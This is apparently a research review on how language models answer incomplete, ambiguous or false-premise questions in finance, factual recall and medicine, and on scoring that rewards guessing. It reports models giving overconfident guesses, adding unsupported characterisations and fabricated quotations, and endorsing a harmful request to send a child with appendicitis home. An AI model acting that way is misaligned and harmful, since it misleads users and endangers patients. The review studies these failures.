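For *RealFin*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 1,178 exam-style finance questions in English and Chinese from public study materials. They made 842 incomplete versions by removing one or more necessary premises. They kept the original answer key, so "accuracy" on the incomplete questions measures only how often a model's assumptions matched the missing premises. GPT-5.1-mini scored 80.6% on the complete English questions and 89.0% on the incomplete ones, but the higher score can't mean that it reasoned better with less information.

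Dai and colleagues then replaced the expected answer with "None of the above" and checked whether the models could explain why no option was justified. GPT-OSS-120B chose "None of the above" for 89.1% of the English questions but identified the missing premise in only 20.7%. The gap suggests that models can choose the right option without understanding what is missing. However, the 89.1% is identical to the model's score before the options changed. Two other models' scores are also unchanged in both languages, so there may be a reporting error.

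### Asking the user or giving both answers

A model could catch some of these errors by comparing the data with the question before answering. Yadav and colleagues tested a prompt that made gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, first state what the user wanted and what each field measured. On 53 items with a single unclear figure, wrong answers fell from 38 to 9, but fully correct answers also fell, from 11 to 0. The model asked the user a question in 33 cases, up from 1. When the data were clearly labelled, the model with this prompt still asked a question in 21 of 53 cases and gave 9 wrong answers, compared with 8 without the prompt.

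Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much an unnecessary question annoys the user. Yadav and colleagues calculate that the check is the best policy only if such a question is between half as bad and about as bad as a wrong answer. If it is less bad than that, always asking is better, and if it is worse, using the model without the check is better. The researchers conclude that the check needs a rule allowing the model to answer when the data match the question.

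Asking a clarifying question helps only if the model can use the reply. In tests by Wang and colleagues, three GPT models answered 93–95% of the questions correctly when the researchers supplied the intended interpretation and a passage containing both figures. When models had to discover the interpretation by asking a simulated user yes-or-no questions, the best score on the full set was 28.9%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 44% in a 50-question pilot, but 46% without asking anything.

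Letting the models ask the user questions raised GPT-5's score from 6.4% to 20.2% and lowered GPT-4o's from 12.1% to 4.6%. In most of its errors, GPT-4o refused to commit to a figure even after the user had replied. Requiring GPT-5 to ask four questions cut its score to 1.5%.

Some of this difficulty comes from the test. Wang and colleagues discarded any question that a model answered as intended in at least two of ten attempts without the clarifying information. That removed many questions that a sensible guess would have answered. Two finance-literate people, who could ask one yes-or-no question per item, scored only 30%. An ordinary user isn't limited to yes or no and could reply "the whole company", which might be easier for a model to use. But GPT-5-mini answered none of the questions in a 50-question set correctly, even when the simulated user could reply freely.

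If a model gives every plausible answer, the user doesn't have to reply. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, tested this with requests for figures from databases. For example, one film might cost $6 to rent for two days and another $6 for six days. The average rental price per day is then $2.00 if the model averages the two daily prices ($3 and $1), or $1.50 if it divides the average price by the average number of days.

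Xu and colleagues tested two Claude and two GPT models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. In cases where a model could calculate both figures on request, it gave both in answer to the open question only 15–58% of the time, depending on the model, even though the prompt asked for alternatives. The fund questions were probably easier in this respect because both plans were already in the table, whereas the models in the database study had to notice that a second calculation was possible.

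The researchers' remedy uses one call to the model to decide whether a request is open and list its interpretations, then a separate call to answer each one. Compared with giving a single answer, this raised the share of open requests that received every answer by 29–63 percentage points, without reducing precision on clear requests. In simulated conversations, it also needed 35–41 fewer user messages per 100 requests than asking a clarifying question. The method suits a question about a fund with two plans, but it is less practical for one like the appeal deadline, where the response could have to cover many countries and types of decision.

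### What has been tested and what is only proposed

Indian financial firms have a legal reason to prevent such errors. SCC Online (2025) reports that, since 10 February 2025, firms covered by the rules of SEBI, the market regulator, have been solely responsible for the output of the AI tools they rely on. SEBI's board had considered the change in a memorandum, *Assigning responsibility for the use of artificial intelligence tools*.

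Yadav and colleagues have some evidence that it helps to require certain inputs, take current tax rules from a dated source, check the data against the question, and give judges data dictionaries. They tested these controls separately, on few models and cases, and don't know how well the controls would work together. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash fetched the deciding facts unprompted, so for them a required input would mainly guard against a later version doing worse.

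The other recommendations are untested proposals. An assistant would label every figure with the interpretation behind it and list the investor's own plan first. If the plan is unknown, the firm would list plans in a fixed order that it discloses to users, and would never put a plan first on the grounds that it pays the seller more. The firm would also keep routine account questions separate from investment advice, and record the interpretation, facts and version of the tax rule behind each answer.

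The study does not estimate how often frame collapse happens in practice. Its questions came from the researchers rather than a sample of real users, and many of the figures in the test with unclear names were illustrative. Yadav and colleagues propose testing required facts, dated rules and labelled figures together on real questions, with people scoring the answers. This would also provide a first estimate of how often frame collapse happens.

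## Answers that are more specific than the model's knowledge

A user can supply every necessary fact and still ask for more detail than the model knows. In an invented example, someone asks when a bridge opened, and the model can reply with an exact date, a year or a decade. The table lists each reply's chance of being right and its value to the user if it is right. The last two columns show each reply's average score, first with no penalty for a wrong answer and then with a 1-point penalty.

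| Reply | Chance of being right | Value if right | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact date | 0.30 | 1 | 0.300 | −0.400 |
| Year | 0.65 | 0.7 | 0.455 | 0.105 |
| Decade | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.285 | 0.235 |
| "I don't know" | – | – | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty of 1, for example, the year scores 0.65 × 0.7 − 0.35 × 1 = 0.105. The year is the best reply if errors carry no penalty, but with a penalty of 1 the decade is best and the exact date is worse than abstaining. The decade scores higher than the year once the penalty exceeds about 0.57, and abstaining is best only above 5.7. The values also depend on the user. Someone who needs the exact day for an anniversary ceremony has no use for a year or a decade, so with a penalty of 1 the model should abstain.

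### Scoring answers at several levels

Language models tend to give an exact date rather than only the year. Yona, Aharoni and Geva describe a case that, like the earlier Einstein example, concerns a date of birth. They found that ChatGPT gave the right year for Mark Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester, but three different wrong days: 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958.

The researchers built GRANOLA-EQ to give credit for correct but less specific answers. They started with EntityQuestions, a set of questions generated from facts in the public database Wikidata. For each question, they looked up short descriptions of the people, places or things in the question and its answer, and had Google's PaLM 2-L use them to list correct answers from most specific to most general. For "Where was Fiona Lewis born?", the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex, England. The test has 12,452 questions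 with an average of 2.9 answers each. In a manual check of 124 questions, the researchers found no false answers. About 6% of cases had an answer too trivial to be useful, such as "a music label" when the question asked which label represents a singer, and 9% had answers in the wrong order.

A reply counts as accurate if it matches an answer at any level. It also gets a score for informativeness:

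informativeness = exp(−λ(i − 1))

Here i is the position of the matching answer in the list, and λ sets how quickly the value falls. If λ were 0.5, the first three levels would be worth 1, 0.61 and 0.37. Wrong answers and "I don't know" both get 0 for informativeness, so abstaining never scores higher than guessing on this measure. Abstentions don't count towards accuracy.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva also proposed DRAG (decoding with response aggregation), an algorithm for finding the level of detail that a model can support. It samples several answers to the same question, with some randomness so that they can differ. A language model then outputs what the answers have in common, or "I don't know" if they share nothing meaningful. The three dates for Bils would become "1958". More samples or more randomness tend to produce more disagreement, and therefore a more general answer.

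With DRAG, PaLM 2's accuracy was nearly 20 percentage points higher when the researchers accepted answers at every level of detail than when they accepted only the most specific answer. The same gap was about 5 points for ordinary answers, which were rarely general enough to benefit. The 20-point gap is between two ways of marking the same answers, and DRAG's advantage over ordinary answering was smaller. In the medium-sized PaLM 2, DRAG cut wrong answers from 50% of the total to a little over a third. Telling the model to say "I don't know" when unsure cut errors by about as much, but the model then abstained on up to 20% of questions, compared with 7% for DRAG.

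On obscure subjects, accuracy on the most specific answer fell steeply, but DRAG's accuracy across all levels also held up. This suggests that models know something about rare subjects, but in less detail. However, Yona, Aharoni and Geva point out that general answers are easier to guess. For example, a model can answer "Russia" because a name sounds Russian, without knowing anything about the person.

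### What newer models do

Ellinger and Groh tested four recent open models on when and where prominent people were born and died. Gemma 4 31B, the largest, gave a correct date 50% of the time, counting both full dates and less specific ones. When the researchers shortened its answers to the year, 83% were correct, so two-thirds of its wrong dates contained the right year. Qwen3.5-9B had the right year about as often (84%), but 61% of its original dates were correct because it added a wrong day or month less often. A few of the answers counted as wrong may have been correct, because the researchers marked a full date wrong if Wikidata recorded only the year.

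Their scoring resembles the bridge example with a penalty of 1. A wrong answer loses 1 point, an abstention scores 0, and a correct answer scores more the further it narrows down a period of 1,000 years. A correct full date scores 1, a year 0.54, a decade 0.36 and a century 0.18. The table shows average scores for dates, multiplied by 100. "Best single level" means cutting every answer to the same level of detail; the researchers chose that level after seeing which scored highest.

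| Model | Ordinary answers | Best single level | DRAG | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −73.5 | 3.4 | −35.8 | 3.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −23.8 | 15.0 | −32.6 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.0 | 29.3 | 36.1 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −2.6 | 29.9 | 20.0 | 15.5 |

For the last column, Ellinger and Groh sampled 20 answers to each training question and found the most specific value on which at least 16 agreed. They then trained the model to give that value directly, or to say "I don't know" if there was none. Training gave the three smaller models their highest scores for dates, although LFM's lead over the best single level was negligible. Deleting the day and month from Gemma's answers would have worked better than training it. For places, DRAG scored higher than training in three of the four models. The effect of prompting was unpredictable. Asking for the most specific reliable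 answer raised Gemma's score for places from 19 to 33 but lowered Ministral's from −12 to −25.

Both DRAG and this training use agreement between samples as a sign of knowledge. If a model has learned the wrong year and repeats it in every sample, neither method will detect the error.

Evidence from a wider range of questions is weaker. In *Granuscore*, Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) scored the specificity of answers from Qwen3, OLMo 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 to 16,689 questions, with lower scores meaning more specific answers. Wrong answers were more specific on average (66.0, against 69.6 for right ones). The researchers suggest that models match the level of detail the question implies instead of adjusting it to their confidence. But the expected answers were also much more specific for the questions the models got wrong (45.8, against 59.4 for those they got right). Questions about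 fine details are harder, so wrong answers could be more specific even if models never went beyond their knowledge.

Yona, Geva and Matias argue that models have become more accurate mainly by storing more facts, and have improved much less at recognising which facts they lack. If they are right, newer models will still give unsupported details, but about more obscure subjects.

Longer answers need a different approach, because one paragraph can contain both well-supported and doubtful claims. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) split answers from GPT-5.2 and four open models into single claims and asked each model how confident it was in each of its claims. When a model's stated confidence in a claim was low, it wrote increasingly general versions, and the method kept the most specific version with confidence above a chosen threshold. On biographies,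 this lowered a measure of error, averaged over different amounts of retained information, by 21% compared with deleting the doubtful claims. A version of DRAG adapted to long answers had an error rate on biographies that was on average 16 percentage points higher than this method's when both kept the same amount of information.

### Claims that go beyond the documents

A model can go beyond its evidence even when the user supplies documents. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested ChatGPT with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites passages from the user's documents. They used 300 documents about efforts to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers.

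The researchers wrote five prompts, from very broad to very specific. The broadest asked for the main arguments for a ban, and the most specific asked for the arguments in one Supreme Court case, with testimony, data and page numbers. They ran each prompt with 10, 100 and 300 documents, except that ChatGPT accepted no more than 100. This produced 10 responses from ChatGPT and 15 from each of the other tools.

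Twelve of the 40 responses (30%) contained at least one unsupported statement. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. When asked to compare two named documents, ChatGPT and Gemini made errors regardless of how many documents they had. Hagar and colleagues conclude that the choice of tool matters more than the wording of the prompt. That is plausible, but NotebookLM's figure is 2 responses out of 15, and the gap could be due to chance.

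Few of the errors were invented facts. The researchers used an existing list of error types, such as wrong numbers and dates, but almost all the errors fell outside it and were classed as "miscellaneous". The researchers describe unsupported characterisations as the main pattern but give no exact share. Several errors were fabricated quotations, and one was an acronym expanded incorrectly. A single researcher classified all the errors, so the classification depends heavily on that person's judgement of what a document supports.

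The unsupported characterisations took two main forms. In one, the tool added a description of a source, such as "written for a general audience", without any basis in the article. This is the same fault as adding a day and month to a known year. In the other, the tool stated someone's opinion as fact, such as a senator's view of TikTok's dangers. Removing detail does not always make a statement safer, because "TikTok is dangerous" is a much stronger claim than "A senator called TikTok dangerous". A journalist who checks only names, dates and numbers would miss both kinds of error.

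### Safe but useless answers

A model can avoid errors by becoming so vague that its answers are worthless. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) trained a model to rewrite claims at different levels of certainty. At a moderate level, it changed a birth date of 8 May 1994 to "1994". At a higher level, it wrote that the person was born on "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". Their accuracy measure deliberately didn't penalise vagueness, so it didn't discourage such rewrites. Goren and colleagues give a personal advice example about a friend who had stopped replying after an argument. At a high threshold, the answer became "Your friend might be experiencing something or be in a particular state".

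The main defence is to give vaguer answers less credit, but someone has to decide how much less. GRANOLA-EQ uses a formula with an adjustable rate. Goren and colleagues base the value on how many known cases a claim rules out:

information = 1 − log(number of cases that fit the claim) / log(number of all cases)

Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39, "born in England" 0.28, and "is a person" 0. These scores are less arbitrary than values picked by hand, but they don't account for what the user needs. For example, "England" may be as useful as "London" to a user deciding which country's archives to search.

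*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored the claims in GPT-5.4's long answers. A supported claim scored 1 in its original form and 0.6 in a vaguer form, a deleted claim scored 0, and an unsupported claim scored -1. The unedited answers averaged 0.846 per claim. Withholding whole answers that seemed doubtful lowered the average to 0.607, because it discarded many good claims. Deleting single claims instead raised the average to 0.902, and also allowing vaguer versions raised it to 0.913. Allowing vaguer versions added little because they were rarely needed. The published totals imply that the method made only about 260 of 11,705 claims vaguer and deleted 620.

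Ellinger and Groh compared models' answers with generic replies that anyone could give, such as "an author" when the question asked who wrote a book. They ranked correct answers above abstentions and abstentions above errors, and preferred the more specific answer when both were correct. Under this rule, the generic replies beat every model more often than they lost, both before and after training. Avoiding errors isn't enough to show that an answer is useful, so they also measured the share of answers that were both correct and more specific than the generic reply. Training raised this share for Gemma from 25% to 32%.

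Training can also push a model towards more detail. *InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) addresses models that give a vague answer although they have the knowledge for a more specific one, such as "the United States" for Barack Obama's birthplace instead of Honolulu. The reward is 1 for the most specific correct answer, 0.71 for the next level, 0.58 for the one after that, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. After this training, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, an older open model, rose from 61% to 75% on GRANOLA-EQ, and its informativeness rose from 53 to 64 out of 100. So a penalty for errors need not make answers vaguer if the reward for detail is large enough.

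Yona, Geva and Matias instead favour hedging, which keeps the detail. A model can write "probably 8 May 1994" and let the user decide what to do with the date. But as Ellinger and Groh point out, the user can't tell from "probably" whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt. "In 1994, possibly in May" would make it clear that the month is in doubt but the year is not.

Information-based scores don't show whether people would prefer the more general answer, so Goren and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol compare 100 pairs of original and more general answers, without being told which was which, and choose the more useful one. It chose the more general answer in 58 pairs and the original in 21, with 21 ties. A human annotator who judged 30 of the pairs agreed with it on 25. The results differed sharply between models. For gpt-oss-120b, the more general answer won 18 of 20 comparisons and tied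 the other two. For GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the study, the original won 12 of 20 and the more general answer only 3. In many of those 12 pairs, the two answers were about equally correct, so the more general one had lost detail without removing an error.

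## Medical questions with key information or the right answer removed

In medicine, sometimes no advice is safe until someone has asked another question or examined the patient, so a vaguer answer is not always enough. Doctors use the term "premature closure" for settling on a diagnosis before gathering enough information, which is a recognised cause of diagnostic error. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) apply the term to language models that give an answer or advice when they should have asked for more information, declined to answer or sent the patient to a doctor.

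Most tests of this behaviour start from exam questions, which have known answers. The best-known tests keep the full description of the patient but delete the correct option. This gives the question a false premise, because a multiple-choice question implies that one of its options is right. When a patient forgets to mention a symptom, the question is underspecified instead, and a model could handle one of these problems well and the other badly.

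### Deleting the right option

*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early experiment of this kind. The researchers took 100 questions from MedQA, a collection based on US medical licensing exams, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked the questions, and the researchers kept the 68 for which the new option was correct.

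Six models answered these 68 questions in both forms. Accuracy fell least for the two reasoning models, by 8.8 percentage points to 83.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and by 16.2 points to 79.4% for o3-mini. The four standard models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) lost between 26.5 and 38.2 points. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons from the patient's symptoms should do equally well on both forms, so the drops suggest that models partly match familiar patterns. But a tendency to avoid the option "None of the other answers" would produce the same result.

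Between November 2025 and April 2026, Handler and colleagues tested newer models on 500 MedQA questions and 490 from AfriMed-QA, which draws on more than 60 African medical schools. They deleted the correct option from half the questions in each set, without replacing it, and mixed the altered questions with the intact ones. The instructions allowed the models to abstain on any question. The table shows how often each model chose an option when the correct one was missing.

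| Model | MedQA, ordinary prompt | MedQA, safety prompt | AfriMed-QA, ordinary prompt | AfriMed-QA, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 53% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 68% | 47% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 73% | 34% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 74% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 82% | 66% |

The safety prompt told the models to abstain unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct, because "it is always safer to withhold judgment than to guess". This reduced the average rate from about 70% to 48% on both sets. Four of the models lost an average of only 1 percentage point of accuracy on the intact questions. Grok 3 improved most on the altered questions but lost more accuracy on the intact ones, so part of its gain probably came from abstaining more often in general.

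The rates in the table may be too high, because Handler and colleagues report no check like the one that removed 32 of the 100 questions in the earlier experiment. Many exam questions ask for the best next step, and when the best option is gone, the second best may be defensible. If 32% of the altered MedQA questions still had a defensible option, and the models always chose an option on those, then with the ordinary prompt Claude Opus 4.7 would have chosen a wrong option on 72% of the remaining questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 34%. These rates are lower than those in the table, especially for Gemini, but wrong answers would still be common.

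### More options and different ways to decline

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, studied how the answer options affect whether models abstain. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and 15 open models on MedQA, on questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and on the JAMA Clinical Challenges, which are real cases from medical journals that ask what the doctor should do next. Each question had one to three wrong options (up to four for MedQA), plus either the correct answer or "None of the Above" in its place.

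The table shows the results for the journal cases. "Accuracy" is how often models chose the correct answer when it was an option, and "abstention" is how often they chose "None of the Above" when it wasn't.

| Wrong options | Random choice | Accuracy, all 17 models | Abstention, all 17 models | Accuracy, GPT-5.2 | Abstention, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 71.1% | 55.8% | 90.0% | 83.8% |
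| 2 | 33% | 59.3% | 36.8% | 83.8% | 63.0% |
| 3 | 25% | 52.5% | 26.0% | 78.5% | 50.7% |

Some decline is expected, because a model that guesses is less likely to pick the right option from a longer list. With three wrong options, the models on average chose "None of the Above" about as often as random guessing would. GPT-5.2 chose it much more often than that, but going from one wrong option to three lowered its abstention almost three times as much as its accuracy.

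Guo and colleagues call the gap between accuracy and abstention the "humility deficit" and report that it grows with model size. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it rose from 23 points for the smallest model to 39 for the largest. But the largest model also abstained more often (19.5% against 7.3%), and the gap widened only because accuracy rose even more. The researchers also describe GPT-5.2 as the model that abstained least, but in their results it abstained more than any other model on the journal cases with three wrong options.

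How often GPT-5.2 abstained depended heavily on how the abstention option was worded. On the journal cases, it chose "None of the Above" about half the time, "I don't know" 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20% of the time. Guo and colleagues treat these as three ways of making the same safe decision, and suspect that models avoid options that give them less authority. But the options differ in meaning. A model that recognises the right treatment and sees that it isn't listed can truthfully choose "None of the Above", but "I don't know" would be false. That might explain part of the difference, although it doesn't make the wrong treatments GPT-5.2 chose instead any safer.

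The researchers also offered "I don't know" alongside "None of the Above", for when a model wasn't certain enough to rule out every option. On average, the models chose it only 5–9% of the time, and GPT-5.2 less than 1%. According to the *CLEAR* abstract, including "I don't know" increases wrong answers, but the results for GPT-5.2 are mixed. Its rate of wrong choices rose by 3 points on the journal cases and fell by 2 on MedQA. When the researchers told it to reason step by step first, the rate fell by 6 points on the journal cases and rose by 7 on MedQA. It answered only 400 questions from each source, so the smaller changes could easily be due to chance.

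Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, found that offering an explicit abstention option consistently led to safer abstention, while larger models and more advanced prompts helped little. This doesn't necessarily contradict *CLEAR*. Models in that study could already choose "None of the Above" before the researchers added "I don't know", and adding a first way to decline may help much more than adding a second.

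### How certain the models said they were

A wrong choice does less harm if the model signals that it is unsure. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this on 500 questions from the same Indian exams. The researchers told five models to state a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer and, where possible, also read the probability that the model computed for its chosen option.

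In their first experiment, the researchers added one of three warnings to the questions. The warnings ranged from a note that some clinical details might be incomplete to a statement that the information might be insufficient to be certain of a diagnosis. Accuracy and stated confidence barely changed. GPT-4o's average confidence was 91% without a warning and 90% with the strongest one. The researchers conclude that models fail to take uncertainty into account. But they had not removed any details, so high confidence was reasonable if a model detected nothing missing.

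In the second experiment, "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" replaced the correct option, and choosing it counted as abstention. The main safety measure was the unsafe confident error rate, the share of all questions that a model gets wrong while stating a confidence above 80%. The table compares the original questions, without a warning, with the altered ones.

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Average stated confidence, original | Average stated confidence, altered | Unsafe confident errors, original | Unsafe confident errors, altered |
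|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 80.9% | 69.1% | 3.4% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 90.1% | 87.1% | 24.8% | 42.4% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 90.9% | 86.3% | 18.0% | 42.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8% | 98.7% | 99.8% | 49.8% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.6% | 90.8% | 97.0% | 22.2% | 82.8% |

The Llama figures can't all be right, because the paper also reports that Llama chose a wrong option on 79.8% of the altered questions, which is lower than its reported rate of unsafe confident errors.

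GPT-5 chose a wrong option more often than GPT-4o did (80.8% against 61.8%), but it stated a confidence above 80% for only about 23% of its wrong choices, compared with 69% for GPT-4o. A doctor who saw these confidence scores could treat GPT-5's lower ones as a warning. However, GPT-5 had a worse expected calibration error (0.60 against 0.49), which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy across all levels of confidence.

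The two small open models became more confident when the right answer was removed. Llama stated an average confidence of 97%, but the probability it computed for its chosen option averaged only 28%, barely above the 25% of an even split between four options. In GPT-4o, the two kinds of confidence were close (86% and 88%), so the computed probability would not have been a better warning. The researchers could not obtain computed probabilities for GPT-5.

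In this experiment, the abstention option "insufficient information" was not really true, because the case description was as complete as before. A model that knew the deleted answer had four unsuitable options to choose from. GPT-5's low abstention rate is therefore weak evidence that it would miss a real gap in a patient's history. Handler and colleagues avoided this problem by letting models decline without claiming that information was missing.

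### Does multiple choice exaggerate the failure?

Patients don't normally give a chatbot a list of options, so Handler and colleagues also tested their five models on 861 questions from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations for which physicians wrote the marking criteria. The models gave an inappropriate direct answer to 30% of the questions on average, from 21% for GPT-5.4 to 45% for DeepSeek R1.

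That is well below the 70% on the exam questions, but the total includes 250 questions with enough context, for which a direct answer never counted as a failure. Without these, the range would be about 29–63%. The models did worst on 181 questions that physicians had marked as low-risk but lacking necessary context, answering without asking for clarification between 73% and 96% of the time. This is as bad as the exam results, so the multiple-choice format can't be the whole explanation.

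The models did much better on 180 questions that lacked context but described a possible emergency, with failure rates of 5–36%. Handler and colleagues suggest that models detect signs of danger more readily than missing information. Different scoring rules may also explain the gap. A model had to ask for clarification on the low-risk questions and direct the patient to appropriate care on the urgent ones, so a model that never asked a question could pass every urgent case and fail every low-risk one.

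For these conversations, the safety prompt told models to recommend immediate care in a possible emergency and to express uncertainty instead of speculating. It reduced failure rates by 4–8 percentage points. When questions had enough context, the models asked for clarification or referred the patient about 3.5% of the time with or without the prompt, so it didn't make them overcautious. The improvement may have been small partly because the prompt never told the models to ask questions. In one case, a patient described recurring hand tremors without a clear cause. With the ordinary prompt, Grok 3 listed possible diagnoses in detail and gave interim advice. With the safety prompt, it mentioned possible causes briefly and put seeing a healthcare provider first, which raised its score from 0.08 to 0.75.

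The safety prompt helped more on 191 questions that physicians wrote to provoke unsafe answers, but all five models still failed on more than half of them. One question described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and told the model to write notes for sending the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed the plan with both prompts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. The question contained all the necessary information, so the two models' error was following an unsafe instruction. Across all 191 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest failure rate with the ordinary prompt (59%), although it had done worst on the altered exam questions. A model's rank on the exam questions evidently does not reliably predict how it will handle other unsafe requests.

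Two of the tested models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, also judged all the free-text answers. The main results use GPT-5.4's judgements. GPT-5.4 had the lowest failure rate on HealthBench, and it may have favoured its own answers. The two judges agreed fairly well, scoring 0.685 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

Free text also creates scoring problems. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested whether six models recommended care urgently enough. On four key cases, their advice was not urgent enough 17% of the time with the benchmark's original answer format and 21% when they had to choose a letter in reply to a naturally worded message. When they could reply freely to the same message, the rate was 50%. But all the free-text replies scored as failures recommended same-day care, and most were conditional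 plans that depended on the patient's next message. Failure looked more common in free text than in multiple choice because the scoring treated the first reply as final. The study recommends letting models ask questions, and giving them scripted answers, before scoring their advice.

### When the patient leaves something out

Some researchers remove facts about the patient. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* reports that a Qwen3 model got 86% of a set of MedQA cases right with full information and 58% with limited information, when the researchers told it not to ask questions. The missing details clearly mattered, but the model still answered over half of the cases correctly without them. A wrong answer to a shortened case may therefore be an unreasonable guess or a reasonable one that happened to be wrong.

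Prompting models to ask follow-up questions can make their diagnoses less accurate, as happened in MediQ, an earlier benchmark cited in *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026). Tests of whether models recognise an incomplete case can also be flawed, according to *When to Stop Asking* (2026). If researchers create unanswerable cases by progressively removing facts from complete ones, the unanswerable cases also contain the fewest facts. A model could then do well by noticing how much information it has, without judging whether the decisive fact is there.

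The most direct evidence about patients comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised experiment by Bean, Payne and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave them scenarios written by doctors. Participants imagined they were the patient, chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website.

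When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases but chose the right course of action in only 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and worse at naming conditions.

Missing information accounts for part of this gap. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only some of the necessary details. In seven of those, the user added symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. One user who was supposed to have gallstones never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

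In another pair of conversations, two users told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in this scenario came from bleeding around the brain. Only one mentioned that the headache had started suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly told that user to seek emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room. The missing detail may not be the only cause of the difference, because models can give different answers to the same message. But GPT-4o could have asked how the headache began before recommending rest.

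More of the loss came later in the conversation. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of their conversations with users, compared with about 95% when they had the full scenario. Users then left it out of their own answers about half the time. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Users did not do much better than that at picking out the correct ones. One participant explained their decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Asking better questions could help a model mention a relevant condition more often, but it would not address users' failure to include that condition in their answers.

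Exam results did not predict these problems. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% where its users scored below 20%. Simulated patients, played by a language model, were also a poor substitute for the human participants. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results for each scenario were unrelated to those of real people. Many tests of clarifying questions rely on simulated users, so their results may not apply to real patients.

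The participants in the experiment weren't ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully or be too frightened to do so. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and current models are considerably more capable. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether real users would benefit.

Evidence from patient records suggests that similar errors occur outside exams. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) analysed 178 failures by a language-model system that reviewed patients' medicines. Only 25 were factual errors, such as gaps in knowledge about drugs. In 51 cases the system was overconfident and recommended acting too early, and in 49 it failed to adapt standard guidance to the individual patient.

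## Why training and test scoring reward guessing

Three chatbots gave Kalai and colleagues wrong answers to the question "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Each could have said "I don't know" or asked where the user had seen the abbreviation.

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining leads models to make some false statements even when the training text contains none. The usual tests give developers little reason to fix this, because guessing earns a higher score than answering "I don't know".

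### Judging statements and producing them

The mathematical part of the argument compares writing with an easier task, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. Half the statements in this imaginary test are valid and come from the same source as the training text. The other half are errors, picked evenly from all the plausible ones. Any language model can take the test, because it computes a probability for every statement. If there are |E| possible errors, the model accepts a statement when its probability is above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. Theorem 1 links the two tasks:

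err ≥ 2 × errᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the chance that the model writes an error, and errᵥ is the share of statements it misjudges in the test. |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is a weak measure of calibration. It is the difference between how often real text and the model's own writing exceed the 1/|E| threshold. If δ is small and there are far more ways to be wrong than right, the model writes errors at least about twice as often as it misjudges statements.

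Suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date. It is right about the 364 wrong dates and wrong about the real one, which makes up half the test, so errᵥ is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0:

err ≥ 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 0.997

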